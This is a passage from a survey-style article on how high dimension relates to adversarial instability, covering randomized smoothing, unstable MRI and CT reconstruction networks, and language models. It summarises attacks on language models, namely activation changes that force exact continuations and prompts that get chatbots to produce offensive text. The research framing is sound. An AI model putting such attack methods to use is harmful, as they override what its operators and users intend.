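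Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a large class of distributions that add independent noise to each coordinate. If the noise strength is fixed, the largest radius that smoothing can certify under an ℓq limit with q above 2 falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q). For a limit on each coordinate (q = ∞), this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube does worse, at 1/d. Varying the noise from input to input does not avoid the problem either, according to a 2021 result by Súkeník and colleagues cited in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*.

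These theorems limit what smoothing can prove from the category probabilities, but they do not show that the smoothed classifier changes its answer just beyond the certified radius. They also hold the noise fixed as d grows, although classifiers may tolerate more noise on larger images. Suppose we enlarge a 32×32 image to 224×224 by copying each pixel 49 times. A classifier that averages each block of copies reduces independent noise sevenfold, so it can handle σ = 3.5 on the large image as well as σ = 0.5 on the small one. The certified ℓ2 radius grows from 1.16 to 8.1, and the certified change per coordinate remains 5.4/255. Averaging destroys detail in real photographs, so the loss in practice depends on how much of that detail the classifier needs.

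Some newer methods exploit this redundancy by smoothing in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* first projects images onto the directions in which the data vary most, so an attacker can no longer use the remaining directions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and uses the result to derive an ℓ2 certificate for the full image.

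Projection helps less against small changes to every pixel. Brightening a whole photograph slightly adds the same ε to each coordinate, and this change keeps its length of ε√d after any projection that preserves overall brightness. To be certified as robust to larger changes of this kind, the classifier must tolerate stronger noise in the remaining directions.

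## Do the same effects appear outside image classification?

Most of the networks discussed so far assign an image to one of a few categories. Other networks produce much larger outputs. Some turn a scanner's measurements into a picture, and language models produce text. A small change in the input can greatly change the output of both kinds, but high dimension plays a different role in each.

### What a scanner cannot see

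A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner does not record pixels. It measures Fourier coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern across the whole image. Measuring them takes time, so a faster scan measures only some of them. If the image is a list x of d numbers, the measurements are

y = Ax + e,

where A is a matrix with m rows and e is noise. When m is less than d, there are at least d − m independent directions z for which Az = 0. Together these directions span the null space, the set of changes to the image that the scanner cannot see. A 256×256 image has 65,536 pixels, so a scan that measures a quarter of the coefficients leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions.

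The measurements alone therefore cannot determine the image, so every reconstruction method has to assume something about what images look like. Compressed sensing, the established approach, assumes that a few numbers describe the image well, for instance because its brightness changes at only a few edges. Under suitable conditions, the reconstruction error is at most a small constant times the length of the noise. A neural network instead learns its assumptions from example images.

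### Why accuracy can force instability

Suppose that two images differ by a length D, but their measurements differ by only s. If a network reconstructs each image with an error of at most η, its two outputs are at least D − 2η apart. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

(D − 2η)/s.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) base an argument on this in *The troublesome kernel*. In one of their examples, a tumour changes the image by 0.4 but the measurements by only 0.00557. A network that reconstructs the image perfectly both with and without the tumour must enlarge that change in the measurements about 72-fold. Allowing an error of 0.05 on each image only lowers the factor to about 54.

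A stable network gives almost the same picture in both cases, so it either misses the tumour or adds one to a healthy patient's scan. Researchers call such a false but realistic detail a hallucination. Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method can wrongly transfer details from one image to another if it does too well on the first. They also conclude that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare events, and that standard training may encourage them.

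The problem arises when realistic images differ in directions that the scanner barely detects. The size of the null space does not by itself cause this, since even a small null space can contain such a direction and a large one may not. When A picks out a quarter of the Fourier coefficients, a random change to the image typically keeps half its length in the measurements, because √(m/d) is 1/2. In a high-dimensional space, concentration of measure makes it extremely unlikely that a random change will nearly disappear. The tumour, however, keeps only 1.4% of its length.

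Instability can also occur when no measurements are missing. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, by Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, analyses the trade-off between stability and accuracy for problems that are not underdetermined. In deblurring, for example, if a blur reduces a fine pattern to a thousandth of its contrast, any method that fully restores the pattern must also multiply noise of the same shape by a thousand.

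### Six networks under attack

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published network designs, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-rays taken at many angles. For a network f and an image x with measurements y = Ax, they searched for a change r that makes

½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − ½λ‖r‖²

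as large as possible. The first term rewards a large change in the reconstruction, and the second penalises a large change in the image, with λ setting the balance. They used repeated gradient steps, much as in an attack on a classifier. Since the network receives only Ar, any part of r in the null space has no effect on the output. The attack instead exploits visible directions that the network amplifies.

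They ran two further tests. In one, they added small but clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether these survived reconstruction. In the other, they gave networks more or fewer measurements than in training.

| Network | Training images and sampling | Tiny changes | Small visible details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, 60% | Severe distortion | Preserved | Not possible |
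| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, 33% | Severe distortion | Preserved | Quality improves |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15% | Severe distortion | Partly lost | Quality levels off |
| Med 50 | Medical CT, 50 lines | Moderate instability | No result reported | Quality falls |
| Ell 50 | Ellipses for CT, 50 lines | No result reported | All lost | Quality falls steeply |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, 20% | No result reported | Badly blurred | Quality falls |

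For Deep MRI, the smallest change was invisible but produced an error that looked anatomically plausible. For AUTOMAP, increasingly large changes to the measurements gradually erased a heart symbol from a brain image. Compressed-sensing methods given the same altered measurements still produced good images. Antun and colleagues found the networks' instability paradoxical, because a classifier must jump from one answer to another somewhere, whereas a reconstruction can vary smoothly with its input. A stable solution can exist without training finding it, as in the classification tasks that Bastounis and colleagues constructed.

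The failures probably have different causes. Ell 50 was trained only on ellipses, so little in its training would have helped it preserve letters. The loss of quality with extra measurements shows that a network can depend on the sampling pattern used in training. Neither result requires high dimension. The experiment with tiny changes is closest to an adversarial attack, but it doesn't compare the networks and the established method evenly. The researchers searched for the worst change for each network, then tested the established method on that same change. A different change may be worst for the established method.

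### Attacking the established method too

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) corrected this imbalance in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a compressed-sensing method that favours, among the images that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest total change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. To attack this method, they computed gradients through the steps of the algorithm that solves the minimisation. They limited the length of the change to the measurements and kept the worst result from several random starts.

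Their most realistic test used knee scans from the fastMRI collection. Each image has 102,400 pixels, and the network receives 17,178 Fourier measurements. They trained the networks on about 17,000 images. The table gives the average reconstruction error on 30 other images as a share of the image's length. UNet cleans up a rough reconstruction in one pass. ItNet alternates between cleaning up the image and correcting it to fit the measurements.

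| Noise, as a share of the measurements' length | Total variation | UNet | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.39% | 8.18% | 7.08% |
| Random, 2.5% | 8.65% | 8.27% | 7.22% |
| Chosen, 1% | 10.34% | 8.67% | 7.67% |
| Chosen, 2.5% | 12.96% | 9.84% | 9.20% |

Both networks were more accurate than total variation at every noise level, and their errors grew less under attack. On simpler problems, including one-dimensional signals that suit total variation perfectly, the networks were about as robust as that method. Genzel and colleagues conclude that the existence of adversarial examples in classification does not naturally carry over to reconstruction.

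This is consistent with the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which applies only to networks that accurately reconstruct images with nearly equal measurements. The knee-scan networks have errors of 7–8% even without noise, so they may miss the details that they could recover only by being unstable. Small details also contribute little to Euclidean error. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that even the winning networks in the fastMRI competition missed some tiny signs of disease.

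One proposed reason for the conflicting results is that some networks were trained on noisy data and others were not. When Genzel and colleagues trained an ItNet to reconstruct handwritten digits from noiseless measurements, its error rose abruptly at about 15% deliberately chosen noise. Adding random noise to the training measurements prevented this. They suggest that the networks in the earlier study were trained without noise. However, Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data included white noise, and the network was still highly unstable. The two groups attacked different trained networks, so differences in design, data and sampling could also explain the disagreement.

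The sampling pattern mattered for total variation as well. In the main knee experiment, the measurements lay along 50 radial lines and made up about 17% of the full set, while the original fastMRI competition used parallel lines and about 23%. Although the parallel lines leave fewer dimensions unseen, chosen noise produced stripe-like artefacts in both the learned and the total-variation reconstructions. The two experiments used differently processed scans, so their errors are not directly comparable. But the artefacts follow the direction of the missing measurements, which suggests that the orientation of the null space matters more than its dimension.

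### Random noise does more harm here

A classifier withstands large random changes to its input because only the component perpendicular to the decision boundary matters, and that component is small. A reconstruction network has to respond to changes in a great many directions rather than just one, since they all carry information about the picture.

A linear map illustrates the difference. Suppose it stretches m perpendicular input directions by factors s₁, …, s_m and keeps the outputs perpendicular. A random change of length η then produces an output change of about

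η·√((s₁² + … + s_m²)/m),

while the worst change of that length produces η times the largest factor. If only one factor is nonzero, as for a single score, the worst change has √m times the effect of a typical random one. If all the factors are equal, random and chosen changes do the same damage.

The results of Genzel and colleagues fall between these cases. They reconstructed 256×256 pictures of ellipses from 10,941 Fourier measurements. With total-variation reconstruction, chosen noise of 8% gave an error of 20.7%, compared with 5.5% for random noise of the same length. With ItNet, the errors were 19.0% and 2.5%. Chosen noise therefore gave about 4 and 8 times the error of random noise, whereas the ratio would be 105 for a single score that depended on one direction among 10,941. This smaller gap may help explain why training with random noise protected reconstruction networks more than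 it usually protects classifiers.

Instability returns when a classifier is added after the reconstruction step. Genzel and colleagues reconstructed MNIST digits from 300 random measurements and passed the results to an ordinary convolutional classifier. They then searched for changes to the measurements that would alter the predicted category. Accuracy was nearly perfect for small changes and fell to zero for larger ones, whichever reconstruction method they used. In the example they show, people could still read the digit as a 9. A system that diagnoses disease automatically from reconstructed scans could therefore be unstable even if its reconstruction step is provably stable.

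### Which hallucinations are unavoidable?

Later work relates the size of possible errors to how far apart two images can be while fitting the same measurements. For given measurements y, the feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced y with an allowed amount of noise. If two images in this set are a distance D apart, a method that returns a single image has an error of at least D/2 on one of them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) measures the worst ambiguity by the largest distance within any feasible set, and extends earlier results for linear scanners to nonlinear ones.

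This distance also limits hallucinations. If a method always returns a realistic image that fits the measurements, its output and the true image belong to the same feasible set, so the false detail cannot be larger than the set's greatest width. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that a method will transfer some false details that are small relative to the feasible set's width if it is too stable, or if it fits the measurements but returns too narrow a range of possible images. They propose algorithms to estimate these widths from sample images, and tested them on MRI, satellite images and handwritten digits.

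The width of the feasible set depends on which images count as realistic. Adding pixels or enlarging the null space does not widen the set if realistic images do not vary in the added directions. High dimension can therefore allow ambiguity, but the theory does not show that it causes any particular hallucination.

Errors also occur without an attacker. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning system for accelerated MRI. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. Some resembled signs of disease, although other scans of the same patients showed no lesions. The 84.8% figure includes artefacts of every kind, not just hallucinations, and does not measure sensitivity to small changes.

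More noise can make it easier for a network to combine stability with the best achievable accuracy. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) shows that when noise is strong, networks can give solutions that are very robust relative to it. The paper contrasts this with very weak noise, where networks often fail to produce highly accurate solutions. Strong noise already hides the faintest details, so a network gains little by amplifying them.

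### Text is discrete, activations are continuous

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, which its layers transform into activations. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

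Tokens are discrete, so even replacing a comma with a semicolon moves the model's input by a fixed distance. The usual limits on the size of a change therefore do not apply directly to text, but they do apply to the activations, which can vary almost continuously. Language models also have decision boundaries wherever two tokens tie for the highest score, at least when the model always chooses the highest-scoring token.

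Carefully worded prompts can get chatbots to produce offensive or sensitive text, which Higham treats as another form of instability. The success of such a prompt does not show that high dimension is the cause, because the wording also changes what the model is asked to do.

### How much text can activations control?

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested the role of dimension more directly. He altered the activations at some token positions and searched for changes that would force the model to continue with an exact text of his choice. In some cases, he controlled up to 1,000 tokens. The greatest number he could control, t, grew in proportion to the number of positions he altered, a:

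t = κa,

where κ is a constant for each model.

Fort then compared the information in the input and the output. Suppose a model has 2,560 activations at each position, each stored in 16 bits, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. One position then holds 40,960 bits, and choosing one output token takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Fort found that controlling one output bit took roughly 16 to 25 input bits, across models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a hundred. At 20 input bits per output bit, one position in this example would control about 131 output tokens.

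An attacker who can only replace tokens controls about 15.6 bits at each position, compared with 40,960 for one who can change activations. If each bit had the same effect in both attacks, controlling one output token would take about 20 input tokens. Fort found that the effect per bit was similar, so most of the extra power of activation attacks comes from the larger number of bits.

He interprets this as support for the idea that adversarial attacks arise when the input has many more dimensions than the output. The regularity is quantitative evidence for that idea, but it does not show that dimension is the cause. A counting argument explains why an attacker needs at least one input bit for each output bit, but not why the actual number is about 20. The models also differed in ways other than width. The rule is based on how many numbers an attacker can change, not how much each has to change,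 so it measures control over the output more directly than sensitivity to tiny changes.

### Wording and formatting

Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can alter a language model's answers. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied details such as separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts that included a few worked examples. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on a task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions.

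Some of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven language models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the variation between templates came from scoring methods that compare the probabilities of fixed answers or require an exact match. Performance varied much less when another language model judged whether the answers had the correct meaning.

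Neither study isolates the effect of dimension, so dimension is at most a suggested explanation for these results. Changing a prompt's format can make it look more or less like the training text, which would affect a model of any width.

### Rounding errors

Rounding produces changes much smaller than any edit to the text. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a relative rounding error of up to about 0.4%. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on the hardware or on how many requests a computer processes together.

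Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured the effect on models that write out long chains of reasoning. The experiments always used the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness. For one model with seven billion parameters, changing the number or type of processors and the number of requests processed together altered accuracy by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

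In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and received 80 different responses. All the responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of calculation independent of the number of other requests, all 1,000 responses were identical.

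These experiments show that rounding causes the differences, but they give no evidence that high dimension contributes. A rounding error can change a token only when the two highest scores are nearly equal. The changed token becomes part of the input to every later step, so the texts can diverge completely. Longer outputs also have more tokens that could change. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, a response of 10,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one change.

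### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked language models of several sizes that they had trained for classification tasks. Without adversarial training (training specifically against attacks), larger models were not consistently more robust. With it, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust but used computation less efficiently. Attackers succeeded more often when they used more computation, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained.

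The results agree with those for image classifiers in that size helps most when training rewards stability. They do not isolate the effect of dimension, because a larger language model usually has more layers and parameters as well as wider activations. A closer counterpart to the pixel-copying experiments would vary the width of the activations while keeping the training text, the task and the model's accuracy the same.
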